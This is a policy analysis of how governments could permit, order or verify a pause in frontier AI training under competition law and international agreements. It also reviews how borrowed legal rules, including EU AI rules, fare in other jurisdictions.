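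In practice, Chinese developers would probably wait for an instruction from the government. Between July 2021 and April 2022, Chinese regulators approved no new video games for sale, and the whole industry had to wait. Officials could similarly stop large training runs by speaking to the developers and the owners of the data centres, without a pact or a published rule. China therefore comes closer than the United States to meeting the condition that one government can bind all its developers. The government could also secretly exempt one of them.

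Open weights make a pause by Chinese developers less effective. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba have published the weights of many of their models, and others can keep improving those models while the original developers pause. This work often takes far less than 10^26 operations, so a limit on large training runs would not cover it.

Open weights also weaken an American pause. The best open Chinese models are some months behind the American frontier, so a 90-day wait could use up a large part of the lead. The lead would shrink most if Chinese developers make most of their progress on their own. If they rely heavily on distilling American models, slower American releases would slow them too.

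### India's power to exempt

Under India's Competition Act of 2002, an agreement between competitors that limits production or technical development is presumed to harm competition, though the companies can try to rebut this. The Competition Commission of India can investigate foreign agreements with effects in India, and the American pact would have such effects because many Indian companies use the four developers' models.

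Section 54 of India's Competition Act offers a quicker solution than anything in the United States or the EU. The central government can exempt any class of enterprises from the Act, for a period it chooses, if state security or the public interest requires it. It has repeatedly exempted shipping lines that share space on their vessels, and it could exempt AI developers in the same way by publishing a notice, without passing a law or waiting for a competition authority to weigh the benefits. It can also exempt agreements that follow from India's treaty obligations, which would help if India joined an international slowdown.

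But the Indian government can only permit the American pact, not order a developer in San Francisco to stop training. If Indian companies complained that the pause was hurting them, the government could refuse the exemption and leave the Competition Commission to investigate.

### State-owned firms in the Gulf

Suppose G42 and Humain want to join the pause. The UAE's 2023 competition law bans restrictive agreements but lets the cabinet decide which companies owned or controlled by the federal or local governments are exempt. G42 has both private and state-linked shareholders, so whether it qualified for an exemption would depend on the cabinet's criteria. The Ministry of Economy, which enforces the law, would be unlikely to challenge a pause that Sheikh Tahnoon supported.

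Saudi Arabia's competition law exempts public bodies and wholly state-owned companies only where the government has made them the sole supplier of a product or service. The law probably applies to Humain, which has no such monopoly and will no longer be wholly state-owned once Aramco, which has some private shareholders, takes its stake. The General Authority for Competition can approve an agreement that benefits consumers more than it harms competition. However, the crown prince could decide to pause Humain's work himself, as its chairman.

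| Jurisdiction | Who could permit the pact | Who could order a general pause | Who would police the pact under competition law |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | Congress, or the president under the Defense Production Act | Congress, by statute | Justice Department, FTC, states and private plaintiffs |
| EU | Nobody in advance with full certainty; the Commission can give guidance | EU legislators, for activity in the EU | Commission, national authorities and courts |
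| China | Market regulator or State Council | State Council or Party leaders | Market regulator |
| India | Central government, by notification | Parliament, for activity in India | Competition Commission |
| UAE and Saudi Arabia | Cabinet or ministry in the UAE; competition authority in Saudi Arabia | Rulers and cabinets | The same ministry and authority |

### What the United States and China would need to see

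No competition authority can make a pact binding on both American and Chinese developers, so a joint pause would need an agreement between the two governments. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* describes an agreement that would ban certain dangerous uses, require tests before release, limit how fast AI improves AI, and let the two countries pause development together if the risks became too high.

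The US government would first need to know that no Chinese developer was training in secret. At the training speed assumed for the earlier examples, a developer would need about 32,000 H100s to secretly finish a run of 10^26 operations within the 90 days. The chips, cooling and other equipment might draw about 45 megawatts. Satellites can find a data center of that size, but they can't show whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions.

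The two governments would therefore need inspectors, or meters that record how chips are used, as well as the usage records that data centre owners keep. Inspections would have to cover state-owned centres, military laboratories and clusters rented abroad. Rivals have accepted close inspection before. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, American and Soviet inspectors spent years checking what came out of a missile plant in each other's country. But a training run inside a data centre is much harder to recognise than a missile leaving a factory.

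Commercial secrecy limits what even friendly inspectors can publish. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. An American developer would worry more about a Chinese inspector. Inspectors could be limited to reporting whether a developer had complied, but the other government would then have to trust their verdict without seeing the evidence.

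Beijing would need the same access to American data centres, including federal ones. It could learn more from public sources than Washington could, because American companies publish accounts and their employees talk to journalists. But it would have reason to doubt that an American commitment would last. A treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and a president can abandon a predecessor's informal agreement, as President Trump did with the Iran nuclear deal in 2018.

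Beijing would also want concessions on chips. If American export controls stayed in place, a pause would stop Chinese developers from catching up and leave them with weaker hardware when it ended. LawAI argues that the more China expects the United States to hold it back in the long run, the less reason it has to make a deal. It therefore favours lifting the restrictions in exchange for a joint slowdown, but Amodei wants to keep them while coordinating with China on safety. The ban on Blackwell sales in this year's defence bill would make LawAI's exchange harder to offer.

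There is also disagreement about who should move first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. He would have the United States pause as soon as possible to show that it is serious, then negotiate, and resume slowly only if China refused a deal. A pause would give Beijing better evidence of American intentions than a speech could, but the United States would give up part of its lead before China had promised anything. This is why Amodei's much shorter waits are easier for an American government to accept.

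The United States and China took a small step in September by setting up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. They could go further by trading chips for inspections in stages, with Washington approving a shipment after each successful round. Each side would risk only one stage at a time, but the risks would differ, because China could expel the inspectors in a day and the United States could not take back chips it had already shipped.

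## How borrowed rules have fared

A pause between rivals needs the consent of both governments, but a legislature can copy a foreign statute on its own. Legislatures have done this for centuries, so there is a record of how rules built around one country's institutions work in another's.

### Legal transplants

Alan Watson, a Scottish legal historian, argued in *Legal Transplants* (1974) that borrowing is the main way law changes. Much of his evidence came from Roman law, which medieval scholars revived and European courts applied long after the empire fell. Watson thought that if rules could survive such a change of society, legislators could borrow them from almost anywhere, even without knowing much about the society that produced them.

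Pierre Legrand, a comparative law scholar, replied in *The Impossibility of "Legal Transplants"* (1997) that only a rule's words can move from one legal system to another. He argued that a rule also consists of the meaning local lawyers give it, which depends on their training and culture. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, a judge could set aside an order that was arbitrary or capricious. American judges can draw on decades of cases when deciding how hard to press an agency about its reasons, but a judge in Riyadh would have to apply the same phrase without those cases.

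Watson mostly asked whether rules spread, and Legrand whether they stay the same when they do. The more practical question for a legislator is whether the copied rule will work. Daniel Berkowitz, Katharina Pistor and Jean-François Richard studied this in *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect* (2003) by comparing 49 countries. They separated countries that had developed their own legal systems from those that had received one from abroad. For each country in the second group, they asked whether it had adapted the foreign law to local conditions, or whether its people already knew the law's basic principles.

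The measure of success combined ratings of the courts, the rule of law, corruption, and the risk that a government would seize property or break its contracts. How a country had received its law predicted this score better than whether the law was originally English, French, German or Scandinavian. Countries that had adapted the law or were already familiar with it scored higher than countries with neither advantage.

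The result supports adapting a rule before adopting it, but it concerns whole legal systems, so it can't be used to predict how a single AI statute will fare. Many of the countries that did badly had received their law from a colonial power, and colonial rule could have damaged their courts in other ways. The sample includes India but not China or any Gulf state.

A copied rule can go almost unused for decades before it begins to work, as happened in Japan. In 1950, during the American occupation, Japan adopted the shareholder derivative suit, in which a shareholder sues directors on the company's behalf. Shareholders brought fewer than 20 such suits in the next four decades, partly because the court fee rose with the amount claimed. In 1993 the legislature set a flat fee of 8,200 yen, then less than \$100, and the suits became common. The EU's 1985 product liability directive similarly adopted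 an American doctrine but little of the American procedure, and at first it led to few claims.

### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

AI law now provides more direct evidence. Schwab and colleagues examined what the EU and 19 countries had written about general-purpose AI by July 30, 2026. None of these 20 jurisdictions has a frontier developer. The sample includes Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, Kenya, India and the UAE.

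Five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and regulators' websites, and found 101 relevant laws, guidelines, strategies and bills. They extracted the provisions on assessing severe risks, evaluating models, banning particular uses or abilities (and detecting violations), and reporting serious incidents. If a full search on a subject found nothing, they recorded the absence as a finding. They used an AI model to propose most of the entries, and a researcher checked each one against the original text. Outside experts then reviewed the findings for each jurisdiction.

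Of the 382 provisions the researchers found, only 85 (22%) are in binding law, and the EU and Brazil account for 44 of those. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding provision of their own. The next table shows that the number of provisions is a poor guide to their legal force.

| Jurisdiction | Provisions | In binding law |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 44 | 12 |
| UAE | 32 | 2 |
| Japan | 25 | 0 |
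| India | 20 | 1 |
| South Korea | 16 | 8 |

The documents name 144 bodies with some role in governing AI, and about four in five existed before they had that role. Only nine are dedicated AI regulators. Five of them have no enforcement powers, and a sixth exists only in a Kenyan bill. The remaining three are the European AI Office and two bodies in the UAE.

Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI models, but only the European AI Office can act on what it finds. Suppose Britain's AI Security Institute had tested the invented model that could attack power stations. It could have warned ministers and the developer, but it has no power to make the developer fix the model or delay its release. The CSET study found that four of its five American proposals assume a capable government. Such a government needs both people who can test a model and authority over its developer, but several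 of the eleven jurisdictions have hired the people without giving them that authority.

Developers have few binding duties to test their models. Of 136 provisions on evaluation, six are binding. According to the study's summary, only the EU requires model developers to evaluate their models, but the detailed findings include a second requirement, in Article 30 of South Korea's AI law.

Most governments have instead given AI work to existing regulators. A bank regulator can act quickly, because it knows the banks and can threaten their licences. But it has no authority over the company that built the model, and its reporting rules were written for older problems. A bank may not have to report a model failure that doesn't cause a data breach, a service outage or a suspicious payment.

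### India and the Emirates

India's only binding document in the study is its 2026 internet rules, which require platforms to report material connected with certain crimes. A platform that fails to act can lose its legal protection for what users post. India also has five provisions on reporting serious incidents, more than any other jurisdiction outside the EU, but none applies to the company that built the model.

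Two of the Indian provisions deliberately avoid penalties. The incident database in the government's guidelines would not expose companies to punishment, and a Reserve Bank of India committee recommended leniency for financial firms that report promptly. This may produce more reports, because a company that fears a fine has a reason to hide an incident, but it also leaves regulators with few ways to act against a company that doesn't report.

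The UAE has more provisions than India but none on reporting serious incidents. Only two of its provisions are binding, and both come from the data protection rules of Dubai's financial zone. Its ethics guidelines are unusually ambitious, but they mostly use the word "should". The UAE has ten of the sample's 24 prohibitions on system abilities, such as the ability to hurt or deceive people autonomously. Most of the other prohibitions in the sample concern what people do with a system.

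Guidance from the UAE's central bank has more effect. It asks banks and other licensed firms to have qualified outsiders review their AI suppliers' cybersecurity every year. The guidance isn't formally law, but an expert who reviewed the study's findings said a bank that ignored it would risk its licence.

Two Emirati AI bodies have enforcement powers, but this is less reassuring than it sounds. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs one of them, a council, and also chairs G42. The other, the Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data, dates only from June 2026, so it has hardly any record.

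Schwab and colleagues did not cover Saudi Arabia. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026) groups it with India, Brazil and the UAE as "sovereignty-shaping", meaning that these governments put technological and regulatory independence first. Such governments are unlikely to copy an American or European system whole.

The study of twenty jurisdictions describes documents, so it can't show whether anyone obeys them. Japan has no binding provisions, but a Japanese expert told the researchers that companies take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". In Chile, a recommendation from the consumer agency led commercial websites to have their chatbots identify themselves as AI. The 22% figure may therefore understate how much these rules change behaviour.

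The result also isn't a worldwide estimate, because the researchers chose the jurisdictions for variety. They built their categories partly from the AI Act, which helps explain why the EU comes out best. They left out defence, court rulings and most voluntary promises by companies.

### Whether the rules need to fit anywhere else

Someone could accept all these findings and still argue that a proposal has to fit only the institutions of the countries where companies build frontier models. If the United States and China make their frontier developers build safe models, people everywhere benefit, and it is hard to see what a weak regulator in Delhi or Abu Dhabi would add.

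In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, argues that other governments will fail to control how American companies develop AI. He counts rules on selling a model as rules on building it when the market is too valuable to leave and a separate product is too expensive to make. His main example is the AI Act. He expects the EU to enforce it only while the burden on developers is small, because a developer facing a larger burden can ask the US government to retaliate against Europe.

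Leicht accepts that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, changed companies' behaviour abroad. But officials wrote it when few politicians were paying attention, and companies adapted before serious opposition formed. He thinks AI is now too prominent for that to happen again. He also thinks trying to repeat this does harm, because American opponents of regulation can dismiss safety rules as a foreign import, and governments elsewhere stop listening to advisers who seem to put a global cause above the national interest.

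Leicht would have these governments concentrate on how people use AI in their own countries. They could pay for defences against cyberattacks and other misuse, and prepare to lose revenue if money now paid to local workers goes instead to American AI companies, which they can't easily tax. In *The Race Worth Winning* (2026), Leicht and Ball similarly argue that such countries can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. In a podcast interview with Tom Reed in June 2026, Leicht also saw promise in allied countries building their own frontier models, but thought it probably wouldn't happen.

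One reply is that the harm can occur anywhere. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual images of children. A developer largely settles whether a model can produce them when it chooses the training data and trains the model to refuse, but people can then make the images in any country where the model is available. A government that controls only local use has to catch each offender afterwards. It also can't assume that a developer's home government will protect its interests, as foreign users of Fable 5 discovered in June. These are good reasons for a government to want a say in how companies train models, but they don't give it the power to insist, and Leicht's argument is mainly about power.

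A stronger reply is that China also has frontier developers. Even a proposal meant only for countries with such companies would therefore have to work in a country without American juries, independent courts or a free press.

Many Chinese models have open weights. SAIIA's *Who Writes AI’s Rules When Someone Else Owns the Machines* reports that these open-weight models now account for more of the world's downloads than American ones. Malaysia built its national AI programme on a DeepSeek model, and Singapore chose Alibaba's Qwen over Meta's Llama. If a downloaded model turns out to be dangerous, Malaysia has to rely mostly on its own institutions.

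Leicht's alternative also needs capable institutions. Anthonio Oladimeji, writing about Nigeria, objects that Leicht has in mind places like Canada, the EU and Britain, which have working institutions and technical staff. Nigeria has 220 million people and a strong technology industry but almost no say in the decisions others make about AI.

Chowdhury and Das (2026), in *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce*, describe what can happen when governments adopt ambitious plans without the staff to carry them out. Both were civil servants in Bangladesh, whose new AI policy proposes seven regulatory bodies and an oversight committee with some of the powers of a court. They expect one of the main bodies to start with about a dozen officials on loan from a ministry, most with no background in machine learning, while the European AI Office has about 140 staff. Rwanda's policy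 needed \$76.5 million over five years, but the government had raised only \$1.2 million by 2023. Ghana and Rwanda have each promised a Responsible AI Office, but neither was operating when the article appeared in April 2026.

South Africa withdrew its draft AI policy the same month. The department responsible had used AI to help write it, and at least six of its 67 academic references did not exist.

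Most of the twenty governments already do roughly what Leicht recommends. Schwab and colleagues found that the great majority of these governments' rules cover how public agencies, online platforms and financial firms use AI. A country that gives up on controlling developers therefore still needs inspectors, reports and penalties at home, and many of these countries are short of all three.

The EU will be the best test of Leicht's prediction about enforcement. He made it in January 2026, before the Commission could fine a model developer. If the Commission opens the investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI that Bloomberg reported in December, it will have to decide how far to go if Washington objects.

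### Whether EU rules spread abroad

In 2012 Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules become global because companies want access to the European market. Greenleaf warns in *EU AI Act* that people use the phrase loosely for several different things. An EU law can apply to foreign companies by its own terms, foreign legislatures can copy it, or companies can follow it where no law requires them to.

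Legislatures have copied the EU's AI Act only to a limited extent. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* found that Peru had adopted AI laws modelled on the EU's, and that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar ones. Schwab and colleagues found that jurisdictions that borrowed from the Act mostly took its category of high-risk uses, and none adopted its category of general-purpose models by name. Chile's government proposed a text closely modelled on the Act, but universities, companies and civil society groups opposed it at public hearings, and the administration that took office in March 2026 has not supported it.

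Governments had more to gain from copying the GDPR than from copying the AI Act. The European Commission can declare that another country protects personal data adequately, and companies can then transfer data there freely. Bhatti (2026), in *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South*, cites a study that found up to 14% more digital trade for countries with such a decision. Bhatti regards this as coercion and urges developing countries to reject EU-style AI rules. But adopting a similar law does not guarantee a decision. India, Kenya, Brazil and South Africa, all examples in her paper, had done so without receiving one. The AI Act offers no comparable reward.

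Brussels can also come under pressure itself. Takshashila Institution's *Is Geopolitics Reversing the Brussels Effect* (2025) notes that the EU slowed the AI Act's rollout in response to lobbying by industry and member states, and adopted a strategy to promote AI after the United States and China announced theirs. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, finds that the Act's influence abroad looks more like "experimentalist governance", in which governments try different approaches and learn from one another's results.

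The dispute over companies is harder to settle. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, predicted that large American technology companies with high-risk systems would be particularly likely to extend EU standards to other markets. Whether a company does so depends on whether it can cheaply sell different versions of its product in different markets. *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation* expects the EU's influence on AI rules to be limited.

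Joel Christoph, whose argument Schwab and colleagues summarise, thinks that AI companies can treat Europe differently from their other markets more easily than companies could under the GDPR. To comply with the GDPR, a company had to rebuild the systems that stored and processed its data, and so had little reason to keep weaker systems for other countries. An AI developer can sell the same model everywhere and give only European customers and officials the full documents on its risks. M. V. Iradukunda of the ILINA Program, an African research group on AI safety, disagrees. She argues that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, so it will be cheaper for a developer that signs the code to use them worldwide.

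Which argument applies depends on the cost of complying separately in Europe. If the EU required a change that meant retraining a model from scratch, the developer would probably sell the changed model everywhere, because a separate European version would cost about \$174 million in rented chips for a training run of 10^26 operations. A separate set of documents would cost a tiny fraction of that. Many safeguards, like the filter Anthropic added for Fable 5, are also separate from the model, and a developer could switch such a filter on for European users only.

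A little extra training for a European version would be much cheaper than starting again, but the developer would have to run two versions. The law firm Slaughter and May says running different versions by region often takes too much computing power. It expects some developers to make changes globally and others to delay or withhold products in Europe.

Testing has features of both cases. A developer needs to test a model for dangerous abilities only once, and can use the results to make it safer for everyone. But the developer can give the full results to the European AI Office and disclose very little to anyone else. An Indian user might get a safer model because of an EU rule, while the Indian government learns nothing about the model's remaining dangers.

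The two sides are closer than they appear, because Christoph makes an exception for frontier models whose risks can be reduced only by changing the model. He thinks the EU could influence those changes if it specifies its rules early enough. So far the detailed measures are in the voluntary code, and a 2026 amendment to the AI Act removed the Commission's power to extend a code to companies that have not signed it.

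*The EU's Real AI Leverage Is Making Compliance the Path of Least* (Christoph, 2026) describes the choice facing a developer that prepares its first safety report under the code. The developer can write the report for Europe alone, or in a form that regulators elsewhere can also understand and accept. The second option would save work, but the regulators would still need to agree on which models to cover. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk but below South Korea's threshold of 10^26, which is only one of three conditions a model must meet there.

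The EU may not be the reason a developer follows the same safety framework everywhere. California's SB 53 would require most of the leading American developers to write one even without the EU's code of practice. Leicht doubts that the code adds enough to California's law to justify the effort that safety advocates put into it.
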